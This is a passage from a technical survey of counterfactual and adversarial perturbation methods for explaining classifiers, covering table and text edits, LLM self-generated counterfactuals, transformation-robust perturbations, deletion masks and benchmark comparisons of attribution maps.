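
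## Edits to tables and text

Columns have names and words have meanings, so people can usually read a change to a table or a text. Keeping the changed input valid is harder. Many values can only change in jumps, such as from married to single. Some columns can't change at all, and others, like age, can only go up. Columns can also depend on each other. For example, an applicant who gains ten years of work experience must also get ten years older. A text has to stay grammatical, and adding "not" can reverse its meaning.

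### The cost of a change in a table

In full, the scaled L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend for tables is

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}, \qquad \text{MAD}_k = \operatorname{median}_j \big|X_{j,k} - \operatorname{median}_l X_{l,k}\big|,$$

where $X_{j,k}$ is the value of column $k$ for person $j$. If five people have the values 1, 2, 2, 4 and 11, the median is 2, the distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 2 and 9, and their median is 1. The standard deviation of the same values is 3.6, mostly because of the 11. Scaling by the median absolute deviation therefore keeps a few extreme people from making large changes look small.

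Their diabetes example used this distance and kept every value within the range in the training data. For a second woman, the search changed two values, setting her plasma glucose concentration to 158.3 and her two-hour insulin level to 160.5.

Glucose and insulin affect each other in the body, but the search changes them independently. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that one use of a counterfactual is to check a record for errors, and a typing error in one column doesn't alter the others. Independent changes are less suitable as advice, since a patient may be unable to change one value without the other.

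The formula has a gap where columns hold categories. If more than half of the people share a value, the median absolute deviation is 0 and the distance is undefined. This happens in most yes/no columns, so categories need a cost of their own. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, use

$$\frac{1}{2d}\left(\sum_{i \text{ numeric}} \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\max_i - \min_i} + c\right) + \frac{m}{2d},$$

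where $d$ is the number of columns, $c$ the number of changed categories and $m$ the number of changed columns of either kind. In a table with ten columns, changing "married" to "single" costs 0.1. Moving someone's age by a tenth of its range costs 0.055, and moving it from the youngest to the oldest also costs 0.1. These relative costs help decide whether the search returns marital status or age.

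Virgolin and Fracaros also specify whether each column's value may rise, fall or change at all. Such rules are easy to write for a table, but nobody can write them for the pixels of a photograph, so image methods rely on generators.

### A network that outputs the perturbation

Most searches start afresh for every input. Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *FIMAP*, a later version of the EMAP paper, instead train a network $g$ that takes an input and outputs its perturbation in a single pass. They first train another network, $s$, to imitate the classifier, because the classifier may be a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), which has no gradients to follow. Then they freeze $s$ and train $g$ to minimise

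$$\sum_n L\big(s(x_n + g(x_n)),\, \bar y_n\big) + \lambda\, \|g(x_n)\|_2,$$

where $\bar y_n$ is the opposite of the label that the classifier gives to $x_n$. For a column of categories, $g$ outputs a probability for each category and draws one at random, using a smooth approximation of the draw that lets gradients through. Each changed category adds a fixed cost $\eta$.

For a linear classifier, the smallest L2 change points in the opposite direction to the weight vector, and Chapman-Rounds and colleagues argue that a well-trained $g$ would learn this direction. For other classifiers, they compare FIMAP with LIME, a widely used method that generates random variations of an input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to variations close to the input. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

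The comparison of FIMAP with LIME used a random forest that separates two interlocking crescents of points in a dataset with two features. Over 2,000 points, the average cosine similarity between the two methods' explanations was 0.936, equivalent to an angle of about 21 degrees. It rose to 0.964 when the 10% of points with the smallest perturbations were excluded. LIME took 214 seconds to explain all the points, while FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and about a hundredth of a second to explain them.

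This is encouraging, but rankings of only two features have little room to differ, and LIME's rankings aren't known to be correct. *ABLE* (2025) reports that methods like LIME often give unstable explanations and fit the classifier poorly near the input. It also combines minimal perturbations with a local model. It scatters points around the input and, for each one, finds a minimal perturbation that changes the label and a second that changes it back. It then builds the local model from the resulting pairs of points on either side of the boundary.

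Chapman-Rounds and colleagues also describe FIMAP's results as comparable to those of SHAP, although the figures in the main paper are for LIME. SHAP divides a prediction among the features by averaging how much each one adds over all the orders in which they could be added. SHAP and minimal perturbations will probably disagree when features are redundant. For the rule "a and (b or c)" at (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0, SHAP assigns 2/3 to a and 1/6 each to b and c, while the smallest change that flips the output changes only a. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) bases scores like SHAP's on adversarial examples, which provides stronger guarantees than ordinary SHAP scores.

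FIMAP's results on real data show how difficult mixed columns are. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year from three numeric columns and five columns of categories. They had to make $\eta$ 20 times as large as $\lambda$, because otherwise the network changed too many categories to be informative. They give three examples:

| Age | Years of education | Weekly hours | Category changed | New prediction |
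|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 → 40.5 | 9 → 9 | 40 → 42.7 | Race: black → white | Over $50,000 |
| 32 → 39.8 | 9 → 5.0 | 40 → 42.0 | Sex: female → male | Over $50,000 |
| 31 → 39.7 | 11 → 5.3 | 40 → 41.8 | Occupation: managerial → sales | $50,000 or less |

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues conclude from the first example that changing the person's race was enough to flip the prediction. But age and working hours changed too, so testing this conclusion would require changing race alone and running the forest again. The second and third rows also look suspicious. People don't lose years of education as they get older, and both people end up at about age 40 with 5 years of education, even though their predictions moved in opposite directions. The numeric changes may therefore reflect general tendencies of the perturbation network more than the features that determined these predictions. On this data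 set, the imitation network's predictions also differed from the forest's for 12% of people, so some of what $g$ learned applies only to the imitation.

### Counterfactuals with no real case behind them

A classifier must label every possible row of a table, including rows unlike any in the training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, point out that this can create small regions that contain no training cases but are labelled differently from their surroundings. The nearest counterfactual may lie in such a region. Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case with the same label without crossing a decision boundary.

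To look for pockets around an input, they sample many points within the distance of the nearest correctly classified training case with another label. They keep the points that have this other label and link any two that lie close together, which forms groups. A group that contains a training case is connected to the training data. For each remaining group, they sample further out until the group reaches a training case or stops growing.

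When a random forest predicted whether offenders would reoffend, 81% of the people tested had unconnected counterfactuals nearby. On average, 26.6% of the nearby points with the other label were unconnected. On housing data, 63% of cases were at risk with a random forest but only 29% with a support vector classifier, which draws smoother boundaries.

Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing search methods on the cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unconnected. On the reoffending data, between 94% and 98% of the results were connected, so the methods ended up in pockets much less often than one would expect from the number of pockets. On a small data set of iris flowers, only 63% to 70% were connected.

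A counterfactual can be connected to a real case and still be unrealistic. In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), Laugel and colleagues also measure how far a counterfactual lies from the nearest training case with its label, relative to that case's distance from its own nearest neighbour. For one iris flower, a method that looks for the closest counterfactual scored 0.82. A method that looks for the most confident one within a set distance scored 12.98, because its counterfactual was far from any real flower.

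A linear classifier always passes the connection test, because the straight line between any two inputs with the same label doesn't cross the boundary. The counterfactual with 0.1 in the unused fourth box of the loan form would therefore pass, as long as the classifier had correctly granted at least one loan.

Whether an unconnected counterfactual is a bad explanation depends on its purpose. In Laugel and colleagues' example, an explanation unrelated to any existing medical case would be useless or even dangerous to a physician using a diagnostic tool. But someone auditing the classifier would want to know that its label changes in the pocket.

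### Sparse edits that small disturbances undo

An edit to one or two columns is easy to read and seems easy to carry out, but it moves the input only just across the boundary, so a small disturbance can reverse the new label. Virgolin and Fracaros distinguish disturbances to the columns the edit changes from disturbances to the columns it leaves alone. An applicant who plans to save £1,000 may manage only £900, which is a disturbance of the first kind. An example of the second kind is an inmate whose edit leaves age unchanged but who may get two years older while waiting for a court.

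They tested this on five data sets (credit, income, house prices, factory productivity and reoffending), using disturbances they judged reasonable for each column. They searched for the best edit with and without requiring it to withstand both kinds of disturbance. With a random forest, the two searches gave nearly the same edit in 54% of house-price cases, 27% of credit cases and no income cases. An ordinary search therefore seldom finds a robust edit by chance.

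After a disturbance, the total change needed to reach the intended result was often 5 to 10 times the planned change, and on the income data it could exceed 100 times. Edits designed to withstand disturbances were between 1 and 7 times as large as ordinary ones when no disturbance occurred, but they usually needed much less additional change after one.

Disturbances to the columns the edit leaves alone can be worse, because a person may be unable to reverse them. On the reoffending data, these disturbances often made the intended result unreachable. On the productivity data, where Virgolin and Fracaros allowed every column to change in either direction, further changes could always correct them.

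These failures also help show what a classifier relies on. The loan applicant's smallest L1 change, without limits, cuts debt by £2,500 and leaves arrears unchanged. But if arrears then rise by a fifth of a month, the margin rises by 0.6 points and the lender refuses again. The applicant would have to cut debt by another £150 to offset this. One can therefore find decisive columns that a sparse edit leaves out by first making the edit, which brings the input to the boundary, and then changing each column in turn. Changing the years at the address would have no effect, because that column has no weight.

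### Minimal edits to a text

A language classifier turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Following the gradient a short way from the embedding of "good" usually leads to an embedding that doesn't match any word, so the search has to try actual replacements. It can't try them all, because with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 230-word review has 6.9 million possible one-word replacements and about 24 trillion two-word replacements.

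Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use a language model to propose the replacements. They first train this editor as follows:

1. For each training text, they compute how strongly the score of its label responds to each word's embedding.
2. They hide the 20% to 55% of words with the strongest response.
3. They put the label in front of the text and train the editor to fill in the gaps. The editor learns which words go with which label.

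To explain a prediction, the method puts the label that the edit should produce in front of the text. It hides some of the words the classifier responds to most strongly, has the editor fill the gaps in 15 ways, and checks whether any version flips the prediction. A binary search looks for the smallest share of hidden words that works, between 0% and 55%. If no version flips the prediction, the method edits the three most promising ones again, for up to three rounds. An edit to a film review took about 15 seconds.

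Ross and colleagues tested the method on three classifiers built from the language model RoBERTa-large. They measured the size of an edit as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original text. They measured fluency by how poorly another language model predicted each word in the edited text, divided by the same measure for the original. A value of 1 means that the edit did not change fluency.

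| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Flip rate | Size of edit | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 95.9% | 100% | 17.3% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 85.3% | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.97 |
| Multiple-choice questions about a passage | 84% | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.98 |

The flip rate is a poor measure of the quality of the edits. For film reviews, it stayed at 99.4% even when the editor was never given a label, but the edits then changed 36.9% of the text instead of 17.3%. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the size of the "minimal" edit depends heavily on the editor.

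A comparison with people suggests that even the better edits are larger than necessary. Other researchers had asked people to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones and negative reviews as positive ones. In the 76 cases where this also flipped the classifier's label, the human edits changed 14.9% of the text on average, while MiCE changed 17.9%, although the people were not trying to find the smallest change that would flip the classifier. MiCE altered only 30% of the words that the people had changed, so very different edits can flip the same prediction.

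### What the edits revealed

One review praised a film's acting and characters and ended with the rating "7/10". MiCE changed the rating to "4/10" and left all the praise in place, and the classifier changed its label from positive to negative. To see whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues searched the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review for words that MiCE had removed or inserted unusually often. When the new label was negative, the three most overrepresented words among the removals were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". When it was positive, the most overrepresented removal was "4/10". Words such as "awful" and "excellent" were overrepresented among the insertions.

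The classifier evidently gives numerical ratings a lot of weight, sometimes more than the rest of the review. The analysis doesn't show how often this happens, because Ross and colleagues selected the shortest edits, and changing a rating takes only one word. Using a rating is reasonable, since it is good evidence of what the reviewer thinks, but it is a mistake if the classifier disregards extensive praise in the text because of it.

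Another edit was to a short story in which Mark takes a single flight in a friend's small plane and jokes afterwards that it was two trips, his first and his last. The classifier wrongly answered that Mark had gone up twice. When MiCE removed the joke, the answer changed to "only once". This suggests that the classifier took the joke literally, though confirming this would require testing more stories with jokes.

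Both edits are more informative than a change to a few pixels, because the changed words have meanings and a reader can see at once that a rating or a joke was involved. The edit also depends on which alternative answer is chosen. Ross and colleagues give the example of a question about where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, with the answer "the drawer". Deleting "not" changes the answer to "on the bed", while replacing "clean" with "dirty" changes it to "in the laundry hamper".

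In other ways, we learn less from edits to words than from edits to pixels. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, which shows how close an input is to the boundary and how strongly each pixel affects the score. Words can't be changed so gradually, and replacing "enjoyable" with "annoying" changes tone, meaning and word frequency all at once. An edit of average size for film reviews makes about 40 changes to a 230-word text, and the flip in the label doesn't show which of them mattered. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of the edit might have been enough to flip it.

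Adversarial examples can also occur in readable text. Replacing a word with a synonym may flip the label even when the text remains fluent and keeps its meaning. The reader can see which word changed but, as with faint noise in a photograph, can't tell why the change affected the label.

### Asking a language model for its own edit

MiCE needs the classifier's gradients, which users of a commercial large language model usually can't get. But they can ask the model what change to an input would have led it to answer differently, and easily check its answer by giving it the changed input in a new conversation.

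*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested such self-generated counterfactuals and found a trade-off between flipping the answer and keeping the change small. Suppose a model refuses loans to applicants who earn less than £45,000, and an applicant earns £30,000. If the model gives £200,000 as the counterfactual income, it would indeed approve the loan at that income, but the example explains very little. If it gives £31,000, the change is small but the model would still refuse. The paper calls the counterfactuals that flip the answer trivially valid and warns that the others could mislead people who act on them.

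To find a small change that works, a model has to predict how it would respond to the changed input. The models in the study didn't do this on their own, and explicitly instructing them to do it in their written reasoning didn't help significantly. The paper leaves open whether this is a fundamental limit. The results date from September 2025 and may not hold for current models, which are considerably more capable.

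A model's own suggestion can still be a useful starting point for a search. If £200,000 gets the loan approved and £30,000 doesn't, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range locates the threshold to within £1,000 after eight more queries, provided that the model answers consistently and has only one threshold in that range. For a text, one can restore the changed words one at a time and keep each restoration that preserves the new answer. The explanation is then based on the model's responses to each version rather than on its own account.

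## Perturbations that must survive transformations

A minimal perturbation to a photograph often no longer changes the classifier's label if the photograph shifts by a single pixel. Some methods therefore search only for perturbations that keep the new label when the image shifts, rotates or blurs. This removes the most fragile patterns and sometimes leaves ones that a person can name.

### Why a small shift undoes the change

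*Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) tested a network on adversarial images that it always mislabelled. The network labelled 68% of them correctly after a shift of one column of pixels, 65% after blurring, and 76% after cropping and resizing. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) describes a network that labelled a perturbed photograph of a Labrador "tennis ball" with 76% confidence. Rotating the photograph by one degree restored the label "Labrador retriever".

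A minimal perturbation stops at the decision boundary, so any transformation that shifts the scores slightly back toward the original class restores the original label. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) measured the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that a classifier no longer mislabels after a transformation. Images from the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step, survived best, and those from an iterative search survived worst. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more adversarial images than changes in brightness or contrast did.

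The other reason is alignment. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a transformation that acts on the pixels as a matrix $T$, the effect of a change $\delta$ on the margin is

$$w \cdot T\delta = (T^{\top} w) \cdot \delta.$$

After a shift, the change has to match a shifted copy of the weights. Suppose the weights along a row of pixels alternate between 4 and −2. They are the sum of a broad pattern, which is 1 on every pixel, and a fine pattern, which alternates between 3 and −3. The smallest L2 change is proportional to the weights. If the image shifts by one pixel, the large parts of the change line up with the −2 weights, and a change that had lowered the margin by 10 points now raises it by 8.

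A change that has to work in both positions can't use the fine pattern, because adding that pattern helps in one position and hurts equally in the other. The smallest change that works in both alters every pixel equally, so it shows only the broad pattern, even though the fine one has three times the weight. It is about 3.2 times as long as the smallest change that works in one position, ignoring the ends of the row and assuming that the shift doesn't change the original photograph's margin.

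The search may not need to include every transformation that the perturbation must survive. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that perturbations made to withstand random noise also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression better than ordinary ones.

### Optimising over many transformations

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the transformations into the search itself, a method they call expectation over transformation. For a target label $y$ and random transformations $T$, they solve

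$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\log P\big(y \mid T(x')\big) - \lambda\, \big\|\mathrm{LAB}(T(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(T(x))\big\|_2\Big].$$

The first term rewards a high probability of the target label after the transformation. Its logarithm penalises a change that fails badly under some transformations. With two equally likely transformations, target probabilities of 0.99 and 0.03 have a slightly higher average than 0.5 and 0.5, but a much lower average logarithm (−1.76 against −0.69).

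The second term measures the size of the change in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. It compares the two images after the transformation because the classifier receives them in that form. This is especially useful when $x$ is the coloured surface of a solid object and $T$ renders the object from some angle, because a change to the underside then adds no distance in views that hide the underside. At each step, the search draws new random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results.

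In 2018, Athalye and colleagues settled a dispute about whether adversarial examples could work outside the computer from varied angles. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and chose a random target label for each. They then tested each image under 1,000 new random transformations, which included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, shifts, rescaling, noise and changes in brightness. The classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. For computer models of solid objects, the average was 83.4%. They also 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and a baseball "espresso" in 59.

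A perturbation that survives transformations isn't necessarily one that people can interpret, since they still saw a turtle. When the classifier didn't label the turtle "rifle", it often chose "revolver", "holster" or "assault rifle". The surface seems to contain something that the classifier associates with a group of related labels, which a quirk of one decision boundary would not explain.

The required perturbation generally grows with the range of transformations it must survive. Athalye and colleagues note that surviving rotation alone takes a smaller perturbation than surviving rotation, shifts and rescaling together. They give no guarantee for transformations outside the chosen range. Randomised smoothing also averages over random changes, but it builds the averaging into the classifier, whereas this method leaves the classifier under study unchanged.

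### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, combine random shifts and noise with a different way of writing the image. They build it from components $P_r$ of many sizes, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and enlarge each to full size before adding them:

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}(P_r)\Big).$$

The search adjusts all the components together so that CLIP's internal description of the image matches that of a given text. The finest component can still produce any noise pattern, but coarse patterns grow faster. In a row of 100 pixels, half with weight 4 and half with weight −2, the gradient for a single value added to every pixel is the sum of the weights, 100. One gradient step therefore moves every pixel by 100 units through the coarse component and by only 4 or −2 through the fine one.

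When Fort and Whitaker optimised the pixels directly, they got noise. Applying shifts and random noise and using several CLIP models together gave the image some structure but no coherence. Adding the resolutions produced recognisable scenes. They report that neither the resolutions nor the shifts and noise are sufficient alone.

The search uses no image generator, so the recognisable content can't come from a generator's training data. This avoids a common objection to diffusion-based edits. The search still favours broad patterns, whether or not the model relies on them most. Fort and Whitaker looked for images that match a text, without keeping the change small, so their result supports this way of searching more than it explains any particular label.

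### Deleting parts of a photograph

Another way to exclude noise is to let the search remove information but not add any. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal makes the classifier lose confidence in its label. A mask $m$ gives each pixel a value from 1 (keep) to 0 (blur heavily), and the search minimises

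$$\lambda_1 \|1 - m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_3^3 + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot - \tau), m))\big].$$

The first term adds up how much of the image the mask deletes.

The second compares neighbouring mask values and penalises abrupt differences. Because it cubes the differences, a jump from 0 to 1 between two pixels adds 1 to the penalty, while the same rise in ten equal steps adds only 0.01. Scattered, isolated pixels therefore incur a larger penalty than a smooth blob.

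In the third term, $\Phi$ applies the mask and $f_c$ is the probability of the original label. The term averages over random shifts $\tau$ of a few pixels between image and mask, so the mask can't depend on exact alignment. The mask is also coarse, with 28 by 28 values that the method enlarges to cover the photograph. The search therefore adjusts 784 numbers instead of 150,528 colour values.

Without these restrictions, even deletion produced artefacts. One mask had fine swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, meant to remove a pole, created sharp patterns in the sky. To check that the restricted masks didn't rely on such details, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed them further, converted them to on/off shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs. Probabilities fell quickly whether they filled the region with blur, noise or a constant colour, although the search had used only blur.

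In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred the spoon and the jar separately by hand, and blurring the spoon reduced the probability of "chocolate sauce" more. They suggest that the training photographs for this label contain more spoons than jars, and this seemed true of the ones they examined. The same test can also show that an attribution map is misleading. Another method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

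The size and smoothness penalties also tended to make the method miss very small objects. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are arbitrary because a probability, an area and a measure of smoothness have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and nothing determines which mask is right.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid this trade-off by fixing the area. In their main version the mask marks what to *keep*, and the search maximises the label's score among sufficiently smooth masks that cover a fraction $a$ of the image:

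$$m_a = \underset{m}{\arg\max}\; f_c(m \otimes x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m\|_1 = a\,|\Omega|,$$

where $m \otimes x$ is the photograph with everything outside the mask blurred and $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels. To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values and penalise the squared distance from a list of zeros followed by the right number of ones. For four pixels with values 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 and a target area of one half, the sorted list is 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9. Its squared distance from 0, 0, 1, 1 is 0.22. This penalty also pushes each value towards 0 or 1, which gives the mask a clear outline.

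The method repeats the search for several mask areas and chooses the smallest one that reaches the score of the whole photograph. If the search is exact, no smaller smooth mask reaches that score, so one mask describes a family of deletions. In practice, the search follows gradients and can miss a better mask. If the areas tested are 5%, 10%, 20% and up, a result of 20% also doesn't show whether 12% would have been enough.

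Masks that delete features resemble flipping sets, and masks that keep features resemble sufficient sets. However, a sufficient set guarantees the label whatever values the other features take, while a mask that keeps features only shows what happens when the others are blurred.

### A mask search from 2026

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a method that makes the replacement harder to exploit. SEAMS fills the removed area with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. It then randomly crops, rotates, mirrors, blurs and recolours the result, and searches for a small mask that keeps the classifier's output close to its original value on average.

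They compared methods by keeping the 10% of pixels that each ranked highest and filling in the rest from the surroundings. On one vision transformer, the original label's average probability was 74% with SEAMS, 56% with the best competitor and 24% with extremal perturbations. The comparison favours SEAMS somewhat, because the test is close to what SEAMS optimises. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the random transformations, since the methods differ in several other ways.

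Trędowicz and colleagues also compared masks from two networks with different designs. They measured overlap as the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover. For masks that preserve the label's probability, the overlap was 0.13 between the networks and about 0.6 between repeated searches on the same network. The masks evidently depend on the network and not just on the photograph, but two searches on the same network can still disagree about a good part of the evidence.

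In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS may keep only one or a few of the berries, because those are enough for the classifier to assign the label. The mask then omits redundant evidence, as in the rule "a and (b or c)".

### One change for many photographs

A perturbation can also depend on incidental details of the photograph. In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues argue that a change computed for one image can reveal little about the classifier in general. They instead looked for a single change that would move many photographs to the same label, using 256 photographs in each experiment. They repeatedly strengthened the parts of the change that most activated the classifier's deeper layers. Shapes typical of the target label, such as nails, gradually appeared, even though the classifier had no adversarial training.

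This shows what the classifier associates with "nail" but not why it labelled a given photograph "screw". *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) describes an intermediate version that changes the label of a whole class of images, such as ostriches, to a chosen one, such as "German shepherd", while limiting the effect on other classes.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, also optimise over many photographs, but they make the change inside an image generator. They alter the generator's internal features by $\delta$, which produces a small picture, and paste that picture into photographs. The search minimises

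$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,T,\,l}\Big[L\big(f(A(x, \delta, T, l)),\, y\big)\Big] + R(\delta).$$

Here $A$ pastes the picture into photograph $x$ at a random position $l$ under a random transformation $T$, and the loss $L$ is low when the classifier $f$ is confident in the target label $y$. The penalty $R$ discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It can also include terms that make the picture look realistic and unlike the target object, so that the search doesn't simply draw it.

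When the photographs showed bees and the target was "fly", the pictures contained coloured circles. An ordinary search over pixels had produced fine-grained patterns with no recognisable object.

### Testing the suggestion on natural pictures

The circles suggest that the classifier labels a bee as a fly when the image also contains colourful round things. But the generated picture may also contain fine patterns that nobody notices, and these could be causing the error instead. So Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

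This is stronger evidence than the generated picture because no search had adjusted the traffic light's pixels to suit the classifier. The hypothesis also predicted a particular wrong label in advance and could easily have failed. If the traffic light had merely covered part of the bee, there would be no special reason to expect "fly".

It still doesn't prove that the circles were responsible, since a traffic light also has a dark casing and straight edges. Pasting in coloured balls, or a traffic light with its lamps painted over, would help show which of these features mattered. For each pair of labels, Casper and colleagues also showed only the 6 photographs out of 50 in which pasting raised the target's confidence most.

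*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) points out that the early tests of this kind were hand-made demonstrations, so they can't show how often such predictions hold. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the procedure in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022). For each pair of labels, they generated ten pictures as before. They then searched 265,457 existing pictures, nearly all natural, for those whose activity in the classifier's last layer before the scores was most similar to that of the generated pictures. They excluded any picture for which the target was already among the classifier's ten most likely labels. They tried the 300 closest matches on photographs of the original class and kept the best ten.

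The method found working pictures for all nine successful cases known from earlier studies. The table gives the results of the wider search. A picture counts as successful if pasting it in raised the share of photographs that the classifier gave the target label by at least 50 percentage points.

| Pasted pictures | Number of pictures | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the classifier often confuses | 50,000 | 6.9% |
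| The best picture for each of these pairs | 5,000 | 19% |
| Clothing to traffic-related objects | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Control: pieces of real target objects | | 10.4% |

For easily confused labels, unrelated pictures succeeded 6.9% of the time, about two thirds as often as pieces of the real target object, which succeeded 10.4% of the time. Some of the associations are easy to put into words. For example, pictures of cats made the classifier label envelopes "carton".

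For clothing and traffic, the generated pictures usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural pictures did. Either the collection lacked natural pictures with the right features, or much of the generated pictures' effect came from something that natural pictures don't contain. A person's description of a generated picture is therefore a much less reliable guide for unrelated labels than for similar ones. Casper and colleagues also mention a failure from the 2021 work, in which natural pictures did not make the classifier mistake traffic lights for flies.

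### Choosing what the change must survive

Every transformation in the search makes some features harder to find. Changing colours hides a classifier's reliance on colour, and mirroring images hides its reliance on lettering. Suppose a classifier relies on a watermark in one corner, and random crops keep that corner a quarter of the time. Averaged over the crops, a weight of 4 on the watermark counts the same as a weight of 1 on a feature that every crop keeps. The search may then miss the watermark, although it appears in every photograph the classifier normally receives.

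The transformations should therefore match how the classifier's inputs vary in use. People take phone photographs at all angles, but a hospital scanner may print its mark in the same place every time, and a search that shifts the images could miss a shortcut based on that position.

Repeating the search with one transformation left out at a time may also help. In the row of pixels, leaving out the shift brings back the alternating pattern, which shows that the classifier responds to exact positions. Testing whether the classifier uses that pattern on normal photographs would require removing the pattern from them and seeing which labels change.

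## Tests in which the right answer is known

For most photographs, nobody knows which features a classifier relies on, so nobody can say whether a perturbation has found them. Researchers can instead compare a method's result with the object's location, which many photograph collections record. With more work, they can plant a feature in the training data, so that they know in advance what the classifier has probably learned.

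### Turning a perturbation into a map

Comparing a perturbation with an object's location requires a map of how much each pixel matters. Elliott and colleagues square the change in each colour value, average the squares over the pixel's three colours, and blur the result. A pixel whose colour values change by 0.03, 0 and −0.06 gets a value of 0.0015 before blurring. Squaring makes a change of 0.1 count a hundred times as much as a change of 0.01.

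With an ordinary perturbation, such a map often misses the object. Elliott and colleagues put this down partly to exploding gradients. A network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, so a well-aimed change can grow at every layer. If each of 16 layers enlarged it by half, a change of 0.01 would have grown to about 6.6 at the end. They therefore add a penalty on changes to the network's internal activations and minimise

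$$\big(M(x') - T\big)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \big\|C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x)\big\|_2^2 + \lambda\, \|x' - x\|_2^2.$$

Here $M$ is the original label's margin over its closest rival, $C^{(l)}$ holds the activations of layer $l$, and $T$ is a target for the margin. They set $T$ to −2, so the search aims somewhat past the boundary. The weight $\lambda'$ was 10,000 and $\lambda$ was 1. In one example, penalising more layers concentrated the perturbation on the object. People can still see the change only in the map, not in the photograph.

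One could instead compare ordinary attribution maps from before and after the label flips. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, object that the map often hardly changes when projected gradient descent flips the label. For misclassified photographs, they replace parts of the network's internal features with similar ones from correctly classified photographs until the network classifies the photograph correctly, then map the features they replaced. Elliott and colleagues' map avoids this problem because it shows the perturbation itself, not a second attribution map.

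### How the maps score

Elliott and colleagues scored their maps in four ways:

- **Localisation.** They keep the pixels above a threshold and draw a box around the largest connected region. The map succeeds if the overlap with the object's true box is at least half the area that the two boxes cover together.
- **Deletion.** They turn pixels grey, starting with the most important, and average the label's probability along the way. A low average means that the probability fell quickly.
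- **Insertion.** They start from a blurred photograph and restore the most important pixels first. A high average is better.
- **Pointing.** The map's highest point has to lie on the object.

The table compares the results with those of Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations. Grad-CAM is a widely used method that combines the activations of a late layer, weighted by how strongly the label's score responds to them. Extremal perturbations are the smooth masks of fixed area. The localisation errors use each method's best threshold. For the perturbation maps, blur improves insertion scores but worsens deletion scores, so the table reports insertion with blur and deletion without it.

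| Map | Localisation error | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 86.6% |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 88.0% |
| Perturbation, no activation penalty | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 81.2% |
| Perturbation with activation penalty | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 85.1% |
| Photograph minus a blurred copy of itself | | 0.14 | 0.59 | |
| Centre of the photograph | | | | 69.6% |

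Multiplying the penalised map by the gradient lowered the localisation error further, to 0.41, the lowest of all the methods tested. The penalty improved every score, but it added only about three localisation successes per 100 photographs.

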